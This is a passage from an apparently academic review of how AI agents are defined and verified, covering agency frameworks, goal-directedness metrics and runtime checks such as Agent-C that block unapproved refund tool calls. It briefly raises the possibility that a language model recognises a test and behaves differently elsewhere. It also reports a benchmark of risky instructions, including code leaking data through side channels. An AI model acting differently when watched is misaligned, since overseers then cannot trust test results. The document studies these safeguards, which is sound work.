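| Autonomy | Trading program with preset fallbacks | Inspection drone that works around a broken sensor | Factory controller that handles unprecedented failures |

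Bent rates a standard vacuum robot as an illustration. It is at the threshold level for environmental interaction, because it can sense and avoid obstacles but not handle objects, and for goal-directed behaviour, because it has one objective and simple plans such as returning to recharge. It reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence, because it stores a map and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it runs for long periods and recovers from ordinary errors. Learning is its weakest dimension. It can't improve with experience, which strictly puts it below the threshold level, where a system is at least retrained occasionally.

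Bent says that static expert systems, which answer questions from fixed rules, are not agents, partly because they don't learn. But learning is not among her three requirements, and a rater who excluded systems for not learning would also have to exclude the robot, which doesn't learn either. Expert systems may still not qualify as agents because, as she also says, they don't interact with an environment.

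Bent discusses two borderline cases. A language model with tools may be an agent if it really affects its environment through them, keeps a clear representation of state and pursues goals in a way that goes beyond pattern matching. Because classification depends on these details, one product can qualify while another with much the same architecture does not. A recommender system, such as one that picks the next video, may qualify if it remembers each user, pursues a goal in optimising its recommendations and has a meaningful effect through what users then do. Bent thinks many recommenders fall short. It isn't obvious how optimising recommendations could help any of them qualify, since her minimum requires more than optimisation.

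Bent also answers the objection that a stricter definition would stifle creativity and exclude valuable research. She replies that the word "agent" is already so broad that it hinders research. Another objection is that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems. She replies that her framework doesn't treat agenticness as a yes-or-no matter and that others can add dimensions. This is only partly true, because the framework's minimum is a yes-or-no test. The remaining objections are practical ones, that nobody can impose vocabulary on a decentralised field and that habits of fifty years are hard to change. Bent doesn't want to enforce anything. She expects researchers to adopt the framework where it helps them, and thinks the present confusion does more harm than changing would.

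### Scores for each dimension

Bent left open how to measure the five dimensions. Lassiter and Bent (2026) address this in *Defining AI Agents* by collecting existing metrics and benchmarks and sorting them by dimension. The result is the Agent Compendium, a public website. An AI tool flags new papers for it, and the research team decides what to add.

One of the metrics, trajectory sequence consistency, measures whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order when it repeats a task. Lassiter and Bent explain consistency with an agent that handles returns for an online shop and can confirm that the item has arrived, put it back in stock and refund the customer. Suppose this agent processes the same return three times:

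1. confirm, restock, refund
2. confirm, restock, refund
3. refund

The distance between two runs is the smallest number of steps that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, divided by the length of the longer run. Runs 1 and 2 are identical, so their distance is 0. Run 3 lacks two of the three steps, so its distance from each of the others is 2/3. The score is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs:

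1 − (0 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 5/9 ≈ 0.56

If the third run had instead been "confirm, refund, restock", turning it into run 1 would take two replacements, so the distance would still be 2/3 and the score still 0.56. Yet in the original third run the shop refunded an item that nobody had confirmed receiving, while in this one it only restocks the item late. An agent that skipped the confirmation every time would score a perfect 1, and so would a fixed script. The metric measures regularity, which is useful for debugging a system but is not evidence that the system is safe or that it is an agent.

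The Compendium also mixes properties that define an agent with properties an agent is required to have. Under autonomy, Lassiter and Bent list metrics for how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm results. Breaking more constraints doesn't make an agent less autonomous, so these metrics can't help place it on Bent's scale. Lassiter and Bent also don't say what score on any metric would move a system from the threshold level to the intermediate one.

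Lassiter and Bent acknowledge several other gaps. A published scale of generality ranks agents by how many kinds of task they have "mastered" without defining mastery, and Lassiter and Bent suggest borrowing criteria from behavioural research, such as reaching a given accuracy a given number of times. They also call for benchmarks of state awareness, which is one of Bent's three minimum requirements, so there is no settled test yet for whether a system meets the minimum.

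*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes the more basic objection that agency is not a sum of components. It describes a personal assistant that detects a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. If the assistant raises the wrong one first, it has failed, even though its perception, reasoning and tool use all worked. The paper instead emphasizes how the components work together. This objection has some force against scoring each dimension separately, though the paper's own minimum requirements for agents are also a list.

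### An inclusion rule with numbers in it

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had a more limited aim, which was to document the most important agents on the market. They explicitly decline to choose among definitions of "agent" or to offer another. But they had to decide which products to include, and their rule is much more concrete than Bent's. A product must meet all four agency criteria:

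- *Autonomy*: it can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
- *Goal complexity*: it can pursue a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions. In practice, it must be reliably capable of at least three autonomous tool calls.
- *Environmental interaction*: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- *Generality*: it can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

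The system must also meet at least one of three impact criteria: it has attracted public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments. It must also meet all three practicality criteria: the public can use it, it works without software engineering, and it can perform general-purpose tasks.

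The researchers screened 95 candidates found with AI research tools, and fully annotated the ambiguous ones before deciding whether to include them. Thirty products remained: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers included Anthropic's Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks through code, but excluded GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding.

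Applying one rule to all products lets researchers collect statistics about them. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of thirty agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. Only four agents had safety documentation about the agent itself and not just the underlying language model. These findings are useful whether or not the rule captures what an agent really is.

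### The six properties of Bommarito and colleagues

Another recent list, from Bommarito and colleagues, has six properties in two groups. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) describe it in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* and build it into a questionnaire for companies. Under this list, a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. It is a full "agentic system" if it also works in repeated cycles of perceiving and acting, adapts its behaviour to feedback and has a defined condition for stopping. The stopping condition is unusual. Bent's requirements don't include one, and Franklin and Graesser accepted a thermostat as an agent even though it has none.

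On a plain reading, the three lists give different verdicts about some familiar systems:

| System | Bent | Staufer and colleagues | Bommarito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum robot | Agent | Excluded, has a single function | At least minimal agency |
| Refund assistant | Agent | Excluded, has a single function | At least minimal agency |
| Nightly script that pays approved refunds | Not an agent, doesn't plan | Excluded, doesn't choose tools | Minimal agency |

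The script has an objective, reads a list and sends money, which is enough for minimal agency. Franklin and Graesser's payroll program would qualify for the same reasons.

Liu and colleagues loosen the list further by waiving properties that don't usually apply to a type of system. A knowledge assistant, which answers questions but doesn't act on anything, therefore reaches minimal agency with only a goal and perception. This matters little, because the classification doesn't affect the risk tier that their questionnaire produces. The tier depends on the agent's level of autonomy and twelve other ratings, such as how sensitive the data is and whether the agent's actions can be undone. A single rating of "high" puts the system in the highest tier.

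### Where two raters would agree

A shared vocabulary is useful only if people who apply it independently classify systems the same way. None of these works reports an experiment in which two people independently decided which systems were agents. Staufer and colleagues report that annotators resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 pieces of information, under 3%. But those were entries such as price, place of incorporation and supported standards, and the second annotator was reviewing the first one's entry.

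Some of the Index's criteria should be easy to check. Anybody can look up a company's valuation or find out whether a program has write access. "At least three autonomous tool calls" is nearly as easy, though "reliably" leaves open how often the program may fail, and Staufer and colleagues used public information without running tests. But to be this precise, the criteria have to use stand-ins for what people care about. A program that makes a single irreversible payment and stops has made only one tool call, so it falls short of the threshold even though its action can't be undone.

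Autonomy is harder to rate. Several of these works use a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, in which the user's role ranges from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, an agent that carries out its suggestions only after the user approves them is at level 1. In Liu and colleagues' summary, an agent that needs the user only to approve certain risky steps is at level 4. The refund assistant does everything alone except that a manager approves each payment, so a reasonable person could put it at either level.

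Detailed instructions don't necessarily make ratings consistent. Liu and colleagues give typical transaction agents, which they describe as executing purchases and payments, 1 out of 3 for "action authority". In their rubric, 1 is for systems that only read or advise, and 3 is for those with "full transaction execution authority". A second rater who followed the rubric would probably choose 3, which would move these agents from medium to high risk. The ratings are only illustrative, and Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation. Still, other users are unlikely to apply the rubric better than the people who wrote it.

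Bent's words "meaningfully and persistently" require even more judgment from the rater. A clean floor stays clean for perhaps a day. A language model that searches the web changes only a few server logs, but those may last for years. A chatbot that persuades someone to sell their house has a large and lasting effect, though only through that person's actions. Bent excludes simple chatbots, which she says typically lack meaningful impact, yet she allows recommender systems to count through their influence on users. One could make "persistent" exact by requiring that the change outlast the program's run, but then every program that saves a file would have a persistent effect, and only "meaningful" could exclude any of them. Turning such words into formulas is a separate problem. Even for classification, two raters can't be expected to agree on the difficult cases, which are the ones people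 consult a definition for, until someone decides how long a change must last and how large it must be.

### What a score establishes and what a proof establishes

The metric closest to formal verification is compliance, the share of tested tasks in which an agent violated none of its constraints. A language model judges whether a violation occurred. The faulty refund assistant breaks its approval rule only after a crash, so if nothing crashes during 300 test refunds, its compliance is 1, even though the model checker found the fault two steps from the start.

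Testing can also miss faults that occur at random. If an assistant breaks the rule in one refund out of a hundred, independently each time, its chance of passing 300 tests without a violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, it would issue about a hundred without approval.

One test in the Compendium compares the agent's success rate under injected failures, such as a tool that times out, with its normal success rate. This test might miss the faulty assistant even if a crash came at the moment that triggers the fault, because it would count a refund as a success if the manager would have approved it anyway. Another metric, worst-case success, counts a task only if the agent succeeds under every variation the testers tried. That resembles a proof in form, but a model checker covers every run of the system model, including those nobody thought to try.

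A proof, however, may establish nothing about how well the assistant does its job. The proof for the repaired version holds whichever actions the language model chooses, so it applies equally to a model that mistakes every request for a complaint and to one that handles refunds well. The shop has to run tests to find out which it has. Tests also run the real program and payment tool, so they can reveal a restart that an engineer forgot to include in the system model. But test results are evidence only about the conditions tested, and a language model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

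### Choosing what to verify

None of these authors promises formal verification, so it would be unfair to criticise their lists for not supporting it. The lists could still help to decide which systems must be verified. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, already uses a definition in this way. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains, the bill covers programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously to complete a task. These programs would have to operate under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user and keep records of their actions. An engineer could try to prove that a program has some of these required properties. But the requirements apply only if the program plans "autonomously", and the maker of a borderline product has an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

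The Index's inclusion rule would be a poor choice for this purpose. It leaves out the refund assistant and every agent that a company uses only internally, because Staufer and colleagues wanted to document prominent general-purpose products. The risk ratings of Liu and colleagues are more promising, though they are hard to apply. They are based on whether a program can execute transactions, whether anyone can reverse them and how many people a mistake would affect. The nightly script would rate high on the first criterion whether or not it is an agent.

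The Index could help modestly with verification itself. For each product, it records what the agent can observe, which actions it can take, what kind of memory it has and which steps need the user's approval. An engineer needs these facts to begin a system model. However, the entries average 14 words, and 227 of the 1,350 contain no information, so the engineer would mostly learn what to ask the developer.

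## The view that being an agent depends on how the system is described

The lists in the previous section classify the refund assistant differently, partly because they name different properties. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that people using the same list could still disagree about whether a system is an agent. To tell whether a system has a property such as pursuing a goal, an observer must first make choices that the facts about the system don't settle. Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a *reference frame* and argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to one.

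### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Their list comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which requires an agent to be an individual, to be the active source of what it does, and to regulate what it does according to norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is not the agent of their tremors, because the tremors follow no norm. A cat that warms her kitten is the agent of the warming, even though the kitten benefits.

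Abel and colleagues split the last condition into goals and adaptation, and match each of the resulting four conditions with a choice:

- *Boundary.* An agent is separate from its surroundings, so the observer must decide where it ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which one can count as part of the person or of the surroundings.
- *Source of action.* A bird that flaps its wings is the source of the movement, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not. To trace an action to its source, the observer must choose the variables in which to describe causes and effects.
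- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always demands 20 degrees could have the goal of demanding 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from these.
- *Adaptation.* An agent adjusts its behaviour to what it senses, and the observer must decide which adjustments count. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the program itself has to change.

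Consider a thermostat that turns a heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Two observers might use these frames:

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box on the wall |
| Causal variables | Temperature, switch, heater | The same, plus the person who sets the dial |
| Goals that count | Any that help to predict the system | Any that help to predict the system |
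| Changes that count as adaptation | Any change of output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule that links input to output |

For the first observer, the thermostat meets all four required conditions. It is a separate box, it operates the heater, the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees predicts when it does so, and it responds to the temperature. The second observer traces the heating back to the person at the dial and notes that the rule "on below 20 degrees" never changes. For this observer, the thermostat fails two of the required conditions and is not an agent, even though both observers agree about everything it does.

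Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but their examples support only the weaker claim that more than one choice is plausible. Someone who wants to know whether the heater will come on tonight has little reason to include the person at the dial, but someone who wants to know who is to blame for an overheated room does have a reason. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave for later work how to define a frame mathematically and how to choose one.

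### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

The choice about goals is essential, because without it the goal condition excludes almost nothing. Suppose "acts as if it pursues a goal" means that the system's behaviour is the best possible way to achieve some goal. Take any deterministic program, meaning one that always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs, and define this goal for it:

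u(run) = 1 if every action in the run is the one the program would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise

The program scores 1 in every run. Any program that behaves differently scores 0 in the runs where the difference shows, so the original program is the best one for this goal. The same method works for a payroll program, a miswired thermostat that heats hot rooms, and the faulty refund assistant, whose goal would include paying without approval after a restart.

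In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that an observer can attribute to any deterministic system some combination of goal and beliefs that makes its behaviour the only optimal one. In effect, the system is taken to believe that it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success. Systems that act partly at random also have an interpretation, though perhaps only a trivial one, such as a goal that they achieve whatever they do. McGregor and his co-authors see the theorem as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. They suspect that such contrived beliefs rarely help to explain a real agent, but their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another.

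A verifier could therefore prove, without reading a deterministic program, that it acts as if it pursues a goal. The proof would be valid but worthless, because it would apply to every deterministic program. The condition can exclude something only if somebody restricts which goals count.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention two ways to do this: exclude the system's own actions from the things a goal may refer to, or penalise complicated goals. They use the first. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse runs towards it 80% of the time. A random guess gives each choice a log-probability of ln ½, or about −0.69. The best prediction from the goal of getting cheese has an average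 log-probability of −0.50, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for any goal about getting cheese. But if goals may refer to the mouse's own movements, it scores 0.69, because the goal "go left" predicts them perfectly. For the same reason, MacDermott and his co-authors think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the variables leave out what the mouse is actually pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

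### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They compare a description of the system as an agent, which pursues a goal, with a description of it as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are simple.

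Let M(agent) be the probability that the goal-based description gives to the observed actions, given the inputs, and M(device) the probability that the input-output description gives to them. If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of system are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions, inputs) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. In each new situation, all four moves start with a probability of 1/4, and a move becomes more probable each time the triangle makes it in that situation. In the agent description, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it takes a best step towards that balloon, except for occasional errors.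 The calculation averages over the four balloons and over different error rates.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better description:

| Path | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
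| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight path, for example, the formula gives

e^(−11.31) / (e^(−11.31) + e^(−18.16)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6.85)) ≈ 0.999

On another path, whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on how the observer describes it. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon, but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent description allows the goal to change, it scores 30.30 against 64.49 for the device description, so the triangle is almost certainly an agent. If the goal has to stay the same, the agent description scores 92.14, and the triangle is almost certainly a device.

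This method avoids the triviality problem because the observer considers only four goals, and "make exactly these moves" isn't one of them. Orseau and his co-authors also describe a general version that allows every computable goal but gives less weight to goals with longer descriptions. A goal that just copies the behaviour then has no advantage over a device description that does the same. But a program that works out the best actions for a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so the device description never needs to be much longer than the agent description. They therefore suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. Since this penalty doesn't count the agent description's planning time, almost everything might then look like an agent, so they would also reduce the weight of goals. These adjustments are sensible, but different observers could make them differently.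 The paper's subtitle accordingly calls the proposal "a relative definition of agency".

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water perfectly, but only by accident. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it.

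Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock in a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The squares are icy, and one time in four the mouse slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

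0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right. An experimenter can find out whether it goes right for the sake of the cheese:

1. Put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Trying to go right now succeeds only 30% of the time. If the mouse switches to left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
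2. Put the cheese back, and make the mouse slip three times in four. Trying to go right again succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse should switch to left. Its policy depends on the ice as well.
3. Hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Restore the link between position and cheese, but put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If it no longer responds to where the cheese is, it had been responding for the sake of what its choice would achieve.

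If the mouse passes, its choice of direction is a *decision* and getting the cheese is the *utility* that the decision serves. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a general version of this procedure correctly identifies all decisions and utilities. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency".

For these interventions, the experimenter must be able to set any variable, or the rule by which it depends on its causes, while holding everything else fixed. After each change, the experimenter must wait until the system has finished learning about it, which may take many trials. The theorem also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, so a mouse that wants cheese but learns badly could fail the test.

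An ordinary thermostat fails this test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because its policy no longer changes.

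The test gives a less clear result for a system built on a language model. Suppose the commands "refund" and "decline" in the shop's payment tool swap meanings, and somebody updates the tool's documentation. The nightly script keeps sending "refund" and so declines every refund. The refund assistant would probably read the documentation and send the other command, although nobody has retrained its language model. If the documentation is one of the assistant's inputs, the assistant has applied its old policy to a new input, but if the documentation counts as part of how the world works, the assistant has adapted its policy and passes the test.

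Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. They describe three people who model the production of a thermometer. The first includes the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, and finds that the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. The second leaves out the blueprint, so the thermometer becomes the decision. The third leaves out the readings, so the thermometer becomes the utility. Abel and colleagues cite the paper in support of a stronger claim, that an agent can be present under one choice of variables and absent under another. The thermometer example doesn't show this, because all three people find an agent and disagree only about which variables are the decision and the utility. The stronger claim is also true, though sometimes trivially. Someone who modelled only the thermometer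 would find no agent, because the model would contain nothing for the thermometer to respond to.

### Whether agency is then a fact about the observer

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence. They argue that it makes agency a property of a perspective instead of an objective feature of the system. This matters to them partly because people rely on agency when they judge moral responsibility and moral status. They also distrust definitions based only on behaviour, because two systems can behave alike but work very differently inside.

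Their alternative is to classify systems by how they turn an input I into an output R:

- *Class I*: R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + noise. The system only scales its input, by a factor that doesn't depend on the input, and it has no memory.
- *Class II*: R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise. A fixed rule T transforms the input, and the result may depend on a memory of earlier inputs.
- *Class III*: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + noise, where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t)). The rule itself changes in response to what the system has done.

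Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent must belong to Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent. They simulated one system of each class and plotted its output against its input. Their Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past, and its plot kept retracing the same loop. When they modified the memristor so that it adjusted its own sensitivity, which put it in Class III, the loop gradually drifted. An experimenter can therefore look for signs of Class III in measurements without deciding what the system's goal is.

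The classification still depends on the observer's choices. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. Class II seems right, because "heater on" could mean the room is at 15 degrees or 18, and a Class I system would preserve that difference. The simulated thermostat doesn't show which class is right, because it turns on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input.

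There is also a general way to move a system from Class III to Class II, which is to count its current rule as part of its memory. Write S(t) for the stored rule, and let F be the operation "apply the stored rule to the input":

R(t) = F(S(t), I(t)) + noise, with S(t+1) = G(S(t), R(t))

The system behaves exactly as before, but F and G never change, so it now follows a fixed rule with a memory. To keep it in Class III, the observer has to say which parts are the rule and which are the memory. Abel and colleagues include this choice about adaptation in a reference frame. For example, if the refund assistant writes itself a note to ask for a receipt above $100, the note could be counted as a memory or as a new rule.

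*Defining Agency* raises a more serious objection. If a system has a boundary only because an observer draws one, the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer to draw theirs, and so on without end. Barandiaran and his co-authors conclude that a genuine agent must define its own boundary and its own norms. A living cell does this by continually producing the parts that keep it going, including its membrane, and it dies if it stops. Abel and colleagues adopt the conditions but drop this requirement, without answering the argument behind it. Under the original definition, the thermostat is not an agent in any frame, because people gave it both its boundary and its purpose.

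That definition would be little help to a verifier, however. Barandiaran and his co-authors allow for agents that aren't alive, but the refund assistant does nothing to keep itself in existence, and neither does most software, so a rule about "agents" would cover almost no programs. Someone would also still have to choose a set of processes and a scale, because the definition picks out a system from a given set, and an animal contains self-maintaining networks at several scales, from its metabolism to its nervous system.

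Kagan and colleagues are also too quick to infer that a relative property can't be objective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving fast relative to the track. Both are facts about the passenger, and anyone who uses the same frame will get the same answer. The scores of 0 and 0.69 for the mouse that always runs left are objective in the same way. But physicists also have formulas for converting a speed from one frame to another, and quantities that are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues offer nothing comparable for agency, so an "agent" in one frame may have little in common with an "agent" in another. They make a convincing case for ordinary software, whose boundaries and purposes come from people, but they give no reason to treat every frame as equally good.

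### Putting the frame into the specification

Even if being an agent depends on how a system is described, proofs about agents are possible because a verifier can state the description explicitly. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), for example, the observer specifies a decision problem with a hidden state. Given a mathematical model of a system, one can in principle check whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about the hidden state and whether it acts optimally on them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent the observer's choices, such as what counts as outside the system and the length of time over which to assess it. Comparisons between systems are valid only if these choices match.

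For a frame *F*, let agent_F(x) mean that the program *x* is an agent in that frame. The shop's rule for agents that can use the payment tool then becomes

for every program x with access to the payment tool: agent_F(x) → G(paid(x) → approved(x))

Suppose the shop has two such programs, the refund assistant and the nightly script, and two verifiers check the rule. The first verifier counts any response to an input as adaptation, so both programs are agents in her frame. She has to examine both, and she will find the violation if the script can read from the wrong list. The second verifier counts only changes to a program's code or to the weights of its language model. Neither program changes these while it runs, so neither is an agent in his frame, and the rule is true because it applies to nothing. His one-line proof would succeed even with the faulty version of the assistant. Both verifiers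 reason correctly about the same shop, and their specifications look identical if they leave out their frames.

A proof that all agents in one frame obey a rule also covers a second frame if every agent in the second is also an agent in the first. The broader frame therefore gives the stronger result for a required property. A proof that a particular program *is* an agent carries over in the other direction, from the stricter frame to the broader one. If each frame includes programs that the other leaves out, a proof in one can't replace a proof in the other.

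The people who make the rule should set the frame before the developer writes the program. Otherwise, the developer could choose a frame in which the program isn't an agent. The shop could also drop the word "agent" and apply its rule to every program with access to the payment tool. Both verifiers would then have to check the script.

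## The view that actions and software should be verified, whatever counts as an agent

People who build safeguards for LLM agents more or less leave the word "agent" out of their rules. G(paid → approved), for example, doesn't mention what kind of program makes the payment. To enforce it, the shop needs a precise rule and a checkpoint where a program can read every payment before it is made.

LLM agents have such a point. A language model produces only text, which can't issue a refund by itself. The surrounding program searches the text for a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments, such as send_refund for order 17, and then carries it out. A verifier can read the call, even though there is no way to look up what the model believes about order 17.

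In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research to rank what would most improve AI security. Formal verification came ninth in importance. They describe its aim as preventing specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without authorisation, and people can work on that without settling what an agent is.

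### Checking a refund before it happens

In *runtime enforcement*, a program checks each action against a specification while the system runs, and blocks or changes the actions that violate it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system of this kind called Agent-C. Its rules combine five basic forms:

- *Before*: whenever the agent calls one tool, it must already have called another.
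- *After*: whenever the agent calls one tool, it must later call another.
- *Seq*: the agent must call one tool and later another.
- *Forall*: every call of a tool must meet a condition.
- *Exists*: at least one call of a tool must meet a condition.

The conditions can refer to the arguments of a call, to the outputs of earlier calls, and to information that the tools store, such as who placed an order. In this language, the refund assistant's rule might be:

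```
before(
  send_refund(order=o), True,
  f:ask_manager(order=p),
  p == o && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

"True" means that the rule applies to every refund. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for every" and "there is", with *t* and *t*′ standing for steps in the run:

∀t (tool(t) = send_refund → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = ask_manager ∧ order(t′) = order(t) ∧ output(t′) = "approved"))

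This is more exact than G(paid → approved), which described a single refund. Here, an approval for order 16 doesn't permit a refund for order 17.

Agent-C also keeps a *trace*, a list of all the calls so far with their arguments and outputs. Suppose the faulty assistant crashes while waiting for the manager's answer about order 17, restarts and tries to pay. If the trace survives the crash, the check goes like this:

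1. The language model writes the tool name, send_refund, and then the arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C fetches any stored information that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and combines the trace and the rule into one formula. Z3, a program that works out whether a formula can be true, looks for some way to continue the trace so that the whole run obeys the rule.
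4. The trace contains no approval for order 17, and nothing that happens later can put one before the refund. No continuation works, so Agent-C discards the call, and the model tries again with a penalty on repeating itself.
5. If the model finds no permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model then reads.

If the crash had wiped the trace, Agent-C would still block the refund because it would find no approval. A *before* rule therefore fails safely when records go missing, but an *after* rule doesn't, because Agent-C would have no record that anything remained to be done.

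*After* rules are also why Agent-C checks for a possible continuation. A rule that the agent must close every file it opens is false of any trace in which a file is still open, so requiring it to hold at every step would forbid opening files. Agent-C waits until the model tries to finish, then checks whether the run may end there. If a file is still open, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, but it can't make the model close the file.

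Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace is compliant, meaning that some continuation obeys the rules, it stays compliant after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. The argument is short because Agent-C allows a call only after Z3 returns yes. If Z3 returns no answer within two minutes, Agent-C blocks the call. The theorem needs no assumption about the language model, which they define as a function from non-empty strings to non-empty strings, so it would also hold for a program that produced random text.

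The theorem assumes that no other process changes the tools' stored information, and it covers only calls that pass through Agent-C. The nightly script calls the payment tool directly, so the theorem doesn't cover it. To cover the script, the shop would have to put the check in front of the payment tool. The scope of the rule then depends on how the shop has connected its programs, which anyone can inspect without a theory of agency.

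### A simpler design, and what the tests found

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had earlier proposed rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but there may be other Bobs. The rule is that before any transfer, the assistant must ask the user to confirm if the recipient isn't a family member. Other possible responses are to stop, perform a preset action, or have the language model reconsider.

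Somebody has to write the condition "is a family member" as an ordinary Python function, and the rule is only as reliable as that function. Agent-C's conditions have a fixed meaning in logic, which makes a theorem possible. But Agent-C also relies on functions that the tools' developers write to read stored information, so the difference is one of degree.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. The other 31 were misses, including 22 programs that leak information through side channels, such as how long they take to run. In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task,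 but the robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two systems on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and each business has a written policy that the agent must follow. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. *Utility* is the share in which it also completed the task.

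| Agent | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
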